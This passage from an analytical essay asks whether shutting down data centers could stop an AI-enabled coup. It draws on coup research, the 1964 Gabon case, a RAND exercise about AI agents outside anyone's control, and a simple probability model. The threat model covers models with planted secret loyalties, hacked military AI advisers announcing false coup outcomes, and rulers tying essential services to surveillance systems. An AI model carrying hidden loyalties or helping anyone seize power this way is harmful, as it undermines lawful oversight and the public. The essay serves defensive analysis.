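Cooling equipment on the surface stays exposed even if the computers are deep underground. Fortune reported that Winter-Levy, the Carnegie researcher, said a data center can go fully offline if it loses some of its chillers. Storing enough fuel for a long siege is also hard. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so 14 days at 100 MW would take about 8.4 million litres, or 280 large tanker loads.

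Data centers are hard to run without people on site, at least for training. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that the main obstacle to large training runs under the sea is how much hands-on maintenance they currently need. Running agents should need less maintenance, because a broken server stops only the agents on it, and technicians can leave it switched off instead of repairing it.

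A bunker could therefore survive a strike and still fail under siege. But a siege needs police or soldiers around the site, so a foreign government with only drones and missiles couldn't mount one. Burying a data center would protect a power seeker better against foreign enemies than against opponents at home.

If the coup is over in two days, the power seeker's stocks of fuel and parts will hardly matter, and his network link will matter most. Marks writes in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that cutting a region's connections would cripple its AI services even if every data center survived. Marks recommends backup fibre routes and satellite links. The power seeker would have to protect these as well as the data center, and other companies would own some of them.

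### RAND's secure data centers

Some proposals for "secure" data centers are mainly meant to stop spies, not withstand bombs. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes sites that would run finished models and protect them from the most capable states at Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's levels. The designers would divide each system into separate parts so that someone who broke into one couldn't easily reach the rest. Data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction, would make it harder to take anything out. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the designs of the most important components do what they intended.

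These measures protect the secrecy of the model weights and stop intruders from altering the model, but they wouldn't stop a missile. The authors think such sites can be built now with proven technology, and they want detailed design and prototyping to start. They recommend the sites for national security and emergency response, not general use, because the sites would have little connectivity, software that rarely changes and few people allowed inside.

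Protecting model weights from theft can conflict with protecting computers from bombs. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires each protected store of weights to stay inside a single building and large transfers between stores to use encrypted disks. These rules make a model harder to steal but slower to move out of a building under attack.

A site like RAND's would keep a power seeker's opponents from secretly changing his model or copying it, but its limited connections would hamper his agents. Its security also wouldn't help if the model already had a secret loyalty when it arrived. The same security measures would then block anyone who tried to remove that loyalty.

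### Who could harden a site?

A government can openly harden its data centers on national security grounds. In *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*, Rough (2025) recommends hardened cloud zones on American soil, duplicate capacity in different regions, local power grids for emergencies, and emergency procedures for nationalising critical computing resources. These are reasonable precautions against a foreign enemy, but a president attempting a coup could also use the hardened sites to protect his own computers and the nationalisation procedures to seize privately owned ones.

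A company leader would need permits, contractors and several years to harden a data center and power it off the grid. A private gas plant would not raise suspicion, because so many companies are building them, but a bunker with its own air defence would attract questions. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* finds that the AI data centers now under construction are not on track to be secure against the most capable states. A company could accept military protection, but the soldiers guarding the site against drones could also occupy it if the company's leader turned against the state.

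A general might benefit from the new data centers on military bases, particularly if his troops controlled the roads to one with 14 days of power. He would still need its civilian staff.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, warns that AI surveillance could enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Domestic opponents of such a regime might have little chance of reaching its data centers, and hardening would make a foreign attack less likely to work too. But leaving data centers exposed to every hostile state to keep such an attack possible would be dangerous, since banks, hospitals and loyal troops may depend on them.

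Governments can use nets, thick roofs and air defence to protect data centers from drones and missiles without stopping police from entering or a court from ordering a shutdown. Private power and military guards, however, make it much easier to ignore such an order. A legislature could therefore allow private power plants on the condition that the gas supplier and the plant's operator must obey a court order directly, even if the president objects. That condition could go in the Army's leases at nine bases. Bids close on January 18, 2027, and the leases last 25 years, so a condition left out now could be hard to add before the 2050s.

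## Would the seizure of power be over before the computers could be struck?

Destroying even an unguarded data center with no power plant of its own would do little good if it happened too late. Coups often end within a day or two, and opponents could easily take longer than that to find out that a coup is happening and agree on what to do.

### Why coups end so quickly

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, explains coups as coordination games, situations in which people do best by doing what everyone else does. He studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with people who took part. Few soldiers want to fight their own army, and those who back the losing side may face prison or death. So each soldier joins the side he expects the others to join, even if he would prefer that it lose. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing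 Power* points out that people on the ground find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress could succeed.

Soldiers who dislike the president normally still obey him, because they expect other soldiers to obey him and to arrest anyone who rebels. Plotters have to change that expectation. According to a review in Australian Outlook, they bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined, which Singh calls "making a fact". They seize radio stations, announce that they have won and occupy well-known buildings to make the claim believable. It becomes more believable if nobody contradicts them. On AXRP, Davidson described another tactic from Singh's book, in which the plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone there has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

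Davidson explained that a minority can defeat the loyal two-thirds of an army if the loyal soldiers don't know how many of them there are.

Coups also seem more likely to succeed when the plotters rank higher. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* gives Singh's success rates as almost 70% for coups from the top of the armed forces, just over 40% for those from the middle and under 30% for those from the bottom. Senior officers can more believably claim to speak for the whole army, but they also command more troops, which could explain part of the difference. The leader of an AI company has no military rank, so he would have to convince soldiers as an outsider.

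AI could make the bluff more convincing, as in the scenario where officers hack the military's AI adviser so that it announces the coup is already over. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a power seeker could hack military communications for the same purpose.

Singh's theory may not fit an army of robots, though, because robots don't worry about ending up on the losing side as people do. A bluff wouldn't win over robots that obey only the lawful government, and signs of resistance wouldn't deter robots that obey the power seeker. Davidson thought that even robots designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis could help the power seeker. If they made up 90% of an army and the other 10% were secretly loyal to him, the 10% would be enough.

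### How long coups last

The political scientists Powell and Thyne keep a list of coup attempts around the world and count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 attempts in their data since 1950, about half of them successful. The seven-day cut-off doesn't show how quickly the plotters took power, so individual cases are a better guide to speed.

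| Attempt | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 2016 | About 10 hours | The president escaped capture and rallied his supporters |
| Gabon, 2019 | Less than a day | The government stopped it |
| Gabon, 1964 | About two days | French troops restored the president |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Three days | Commanders balked at attacking parliament |
| Republic of the Congo, 1966 | Ten days | The government held out with the help of Cuban troops |

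These attempts all failed, and failed coups are easier to time because they have a clear end. A successful coup may be effectively over within hours, once the last undecided officers give up on the old government, but nobody can say exactly when that happens.

DW's *Coup failure* reports that the coup plotters in Turkey quickly arrested the heads of the army, navy, air force and gendarmerie, seized the state broadcaster and had far more firepower than the loyal forces. But they failed to capture President Erdoğan, who addressed the country through a FaceTime video call, according to DNA India. Singh told WNYC Studios that a coup "has to appear to be inevitable", so plotters should control the main stations and shut down the rest.

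During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, President Erdoğan needed a working phone network to call the public into the streets. Opponents of an AI-enabled seizure of power who cut a region's communications to isolate a data center might also silence the person best able to rally the country.

Most of this evidence comes from countries unlike the ones with the largest data centers. Coups are rare in mature democracies, and Davidson said that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to as well. A plotter would find it harder to convince them that everyone else had changed sides, so the attempt might take longer or fail at once.

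### The coup that France reversed

On the night of February 17, 1964, about 150 Gabonese soldiers, gendarmes and police seized the presidential palace in Libreville, arrested President Léon M'ba, and took the post office and the radio station. *Gabon Revolt* (1964) reports that they forced him to sign his resignation. He also conceded defeat on the radio. Nobody had fired a shot, and the public hardly reacted. By the next morning the plotters seemed to have won the way Singh describes.

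President de Gaulle decided to put M'ba back in power. France had a treaty with Gabon, 150 soldiers already in the country and more in Senegal and the Republic of the Congo. French reinforcements landed on February 18. The plotters had closed the airport but left the runway clear, according to Time's *Gabon, West Germany*. On February 19 the French took the rebels' main camp in five hours, killing at least 18 Gabonese soldiers. M'ba was president again on February 20, according to *Gabon Coup Reversed* (1964).

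Davidson and colleagues wrongly date this coup to 1963 and count it as a success, although the plotters lost power after about two days. The coup still supports their broader point that a few soldiers can take a capital if the rest of the army stands aside. But it also shows that a coup can succeed at home and fail days later because of an outside force that the plotters can't bluff. The French troops were much stronger than the rebels and had no careers in the Gabonese army to protect.

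France had several advantages that opponents of an AI-enabled coup might lack. The plotters had announced themselves on the radio, so nobody had to work out who was responsible. One man could decide to intervene, and his troops were a short flight away. Gabon's vice president was still free and formally asked for help on February 18, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Gabon (1960-present)*. Even so, France had recently disapproved of coups in Congo, Dahomey and Togo but let them stand.

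### From noticing to taking effect

Opponents of a coup have to notice that something is wrong, work out who is behind it and which computers they are using, decide what to do, and do it. Even then, the shutdown may not take effect at once if a site has its own generators or the power seeker can move his work elsewhere.

Carrying out a decision can be the fastest part of a response, as when Anthropic switched off two models within hours of a government order. Noticing and investigating a problem can take much longer, as in Microsoft's fifty-day response to the report on Unit 8200.

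*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that shows why officials may hesitate to act after noticing an attack. RAND ran it four times from spring 2025, each time with 11 to 14 players, including current and former US officials. They acted as the president's senior national security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

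The players wanted to respond differently depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want China in an international coalition. Against a runaway AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They couldn't prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so they badly wanted to know who the attacker was.

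Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. This gives some support to the argument that opponents could stop a coup by shutting down computers, since they could act before identifying the plotters. The players also said that fear of further attacks would make them favour more aggressive action.

But the players doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of the vehicles, robots and control systems under attack. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and they would have needed help from the companies that make and run them, some of them foreign. They wanted detailed plans beforehand and, ideally, physical off-switches. Players in one run added that the attack could make ordinary communications unreliable when officials needed to coordinate with companies and allies.

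The exercise can't show how long attribution takes, because its designers scripted the one-week gap. They also built the scenario around an unknown attacker, so it isn't surprising that the players discussed attribution at length. The attacker turned out to be an AI with no human master, which would be easier for officials to unite against than a president or a popular business leader.

A human plotter could also mislead investigators on purpose. If a head of state attacked his own country's infrastructure and blamed a foreign power, advisers like the ones in the exercise might recommend sending loyal troops abroad when they were needed at home. They would also be giving that advice to the president behind the attack.

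### A simple model of the race

Suppose a seizure of power takes *a* days on average to settle, meaning that most soldiers and officials accept the new ruler as the winner, and stopping his computers takes *b* days on average. The simplest assumption is that these times are independent and exponentially distributed. This means that neither event affects the other, and that each one, until it happens, is equally likely to happen at any moment, however much time has passed.

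At any moment, the seizure is then settling at a rate of 1/*a* per day and the response is succeeding at a rate of 1/*b* per day. The chance that the seizure settles first is its share of the two rates added together:

(1/a) ÷ (1/a + 1/b) = b ÷ (a + b).

If the seizure takes 2 days on average and the response takes 5, the chance that the seizure finishes first is 5 ÷ 7, or about 71%. The other rows in the table use the same formula. The times are illustrations, not measurements.

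| Situation | Average time to settle | Average time to respond | Chance the seizure settles first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden coup, unprepared opponents | 2 days | 5 days | 71% |
| Sudden coup, well-prepared opponents | 2 days | 1 day | 33% |
| Coup as short as Turkey's | 10 hours | 5 days | 92% |
| Company builds weapons, police act | 180 days | 60 days | 25% |
| Company builds weapons, government sues | 180 days | 3 years | 86% |

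Opponents have an even chance of stopping a coup only if they act as fast as the plotters. If the coup takes 10 hours, they would need to notice it, understand it and shut down the computers in an average of 10 hours.

The model is probably too kind to the opponents. It gives a response that takes five days on average an 18% chance of succeeding within the first day, which is unlikely if several people have to act one after another. Suppose instead that there are five steps and each takes a day on average. Against a seizure that takes two days on average, each step has a two-thirds chance of finishing before the seizure settles, so the chance of completing all five in time is

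(2/3)⁵ ≈ 13%.

The seizure then settles before the opponents finish responding 87% of the time, although their average response still takes five days. If they had arranged beforehand how to detect a coup, whom to trust and when to act, only the last two steps would remain, and their chance of finishing first would rise from 13% to (2/3)², or about 44%.

The two times aren't really independent either. A plotter can choose a night when his opponents are slow to react, or begin by arresting the people who would order a shutdown. But early resistance can keep soldiers undecided and make the seizure take longer. It may also be that nobody ever tries to stop the computers. If the chance of that is 50%, the 71% in the first row becomes 86%.

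The model also assumes that whoever wins the race ends up in power, which may be wrong. In Gabon the plotters won the race but still lost power. The opponents could also strike the computers in time and still lose the country, if the power seeker had already used them to get the weapons or information he wanted.

### How the timing differs by route

Suppose a general planning a sudden coup already has drones in his depots and hidden loyalties in the army's software. On the day of the coup, he needs computing only to hack communications and send out false messages. A data center's owner or staff could switch it off within minutes if they knew what it was doing. Most other opponents would need longer to stop the computing than he would need to take power. Their best chance would have been months earlier, while he was still using AI to design the drones or plant the loyalties, but perhaps nobody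 suspected him then.

A shutdown on the day of the coup could still help by showing undecided soldiers that someone was resisting. If a loyal commander announced on television that the general's computers were off, the coup would look less inevitable. The announcement would have no effect on the general's drones, and it would sway soldiers only if they heard it, believed it and thought he needed the computers.

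Davidson's example of a slow erosion of checks on a president is Venezuela, a healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Hugo Chávez went to prison for leading a failed military coup there in 1992, but was elected president in 1998. He and his successor then weakened the courts and the legislature over two decades. Opponents had far more time to respond than in a sudden coup, but there was no single day when everyone would have agreed that democracy had just ended.

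The model is of little use for this route, because the response may never begin. Opponents could agree beforehand on clear signs that a president had gone too far, such as cancelling an election or openly defying the supreme court. But a careful president could avoid those acts or delay them until he had replaced everyone able to respond.

Anyone who did act could look like the one staging a coup. Four weeks before the Gabonese officers seized the palace, M'ba had dissolved the legislature and written election rules that only his own party could easily meet. France still treated him as the lawful president and the officers as rebels. Allies, courts and much of the public could also treat an official as a rebel for shutting down a president's data centers after years of gradual abuses.

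A company leader who used AI to run factories and build an army would need his data centers for months, so a shutdown has the best chance of coming in time against this kind of takeover, provided that someone notices the build-up.

Davidson and colleagues point out that the leader could hide the company's size behind subsidiaries, businesses owned by his allies and misleading accounts. He could also delay lawsuits and new laws, since blocking political action is usually easier than starting it.

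Challenging him could also shorten the time available. In their antitrust scenario, the factories already exist, and the leader orders weapons only when the government tries to break up his company. Suppose the factories could produce enough drones in 14 days on average, and police would need 60 days to close the data centers. The chance that the leader wins the race would be

60 ÷ (14 + 60) ≈ 81%,

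compared with 25% if he needed 180 days. A government that suspected such a plan should therefore be ready to close the data centers on the day it announces the lawsuit.

### After the seizure

A leader who wins a coup still has to govern. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* finds that leaders who took power in a coup stayed in power for about 5.4 years on average, and those who illegally extended their power stayed for about 10.8 years afterward. A ruler who used AI in place of officials, soldiers and workers would depend on his data centers throughout his rule.

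Past military rulers depended on people's cooperation. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became very unpopular and eventually returned the country to more democratic rule because it couldn't govern without wider cooperation. A ruler who used AI to replace workers who went on strike would need that cooperation much less.

Someone who seized power with AI would probably be most exposed in the first months. The AI would have taken over some government work by then, but people would still guard the buildings, run the power plants and command much of the army. He would rely on them while preparing to replace them, and some of them would realize it.

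The person seizing power could make himself safer by disarming his opponents. He might dismiss the army units he didn't trust, take weapons away from the police and use robots that run on their own computers to guard data centers. Those robots would keep protecting a site during an outage while technicians tried to restart it. Building more sites in secret would also leave any remaining opponents with less to gain from attacking any one site.

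A ruler might be able to deter even opponents he couldn't disarm. If AI ran the hospitals, paid pensions and organised food deliveries, shutting it down would hurt the public before it hurt him. South Korea needed more than a month to restore its government systems after one fire, even though it still had its civil servants. A ruler could run essential services on the same machines as his surveillance, so that nobody could stop one without the other. He could also threaten the engineers' families.

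Foreign governments would be harder to disarm. Davidson and colleagues note that other countries could prevent a ruler who controlled only one state from staying in power forever, although he might negotiate lasting treaties against interference. Nuclear weapons could also protect him, and a foreign government would need a strong reason of its own to attack.

A late shutdown also raises the problem of who would take over. France reversed the coup in Gabon quickly, partly because M'ba was alive and his vice president was free to ask for help. Several years into an AI-run dictatorship, there might be no elected president to restore, no working parliament and few experienced officials. The soldiers who stopped the computers might keep power.

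How much this lasting exposure helps the ruler's opponents depends on whether it shrinks over time. If there were a 10% chance each year that someone would bring him down by stopping his computers, the total chance would be about 43% over 5.4 years and 68% over 10.8 years. But if the chance started at 10% and halved every year as he disarmed his opponents, the total would reach only about 19%, however long he ruled. More than half of that chance would come in the first year, when his opponents might still be arguing about whether the coup was legal.
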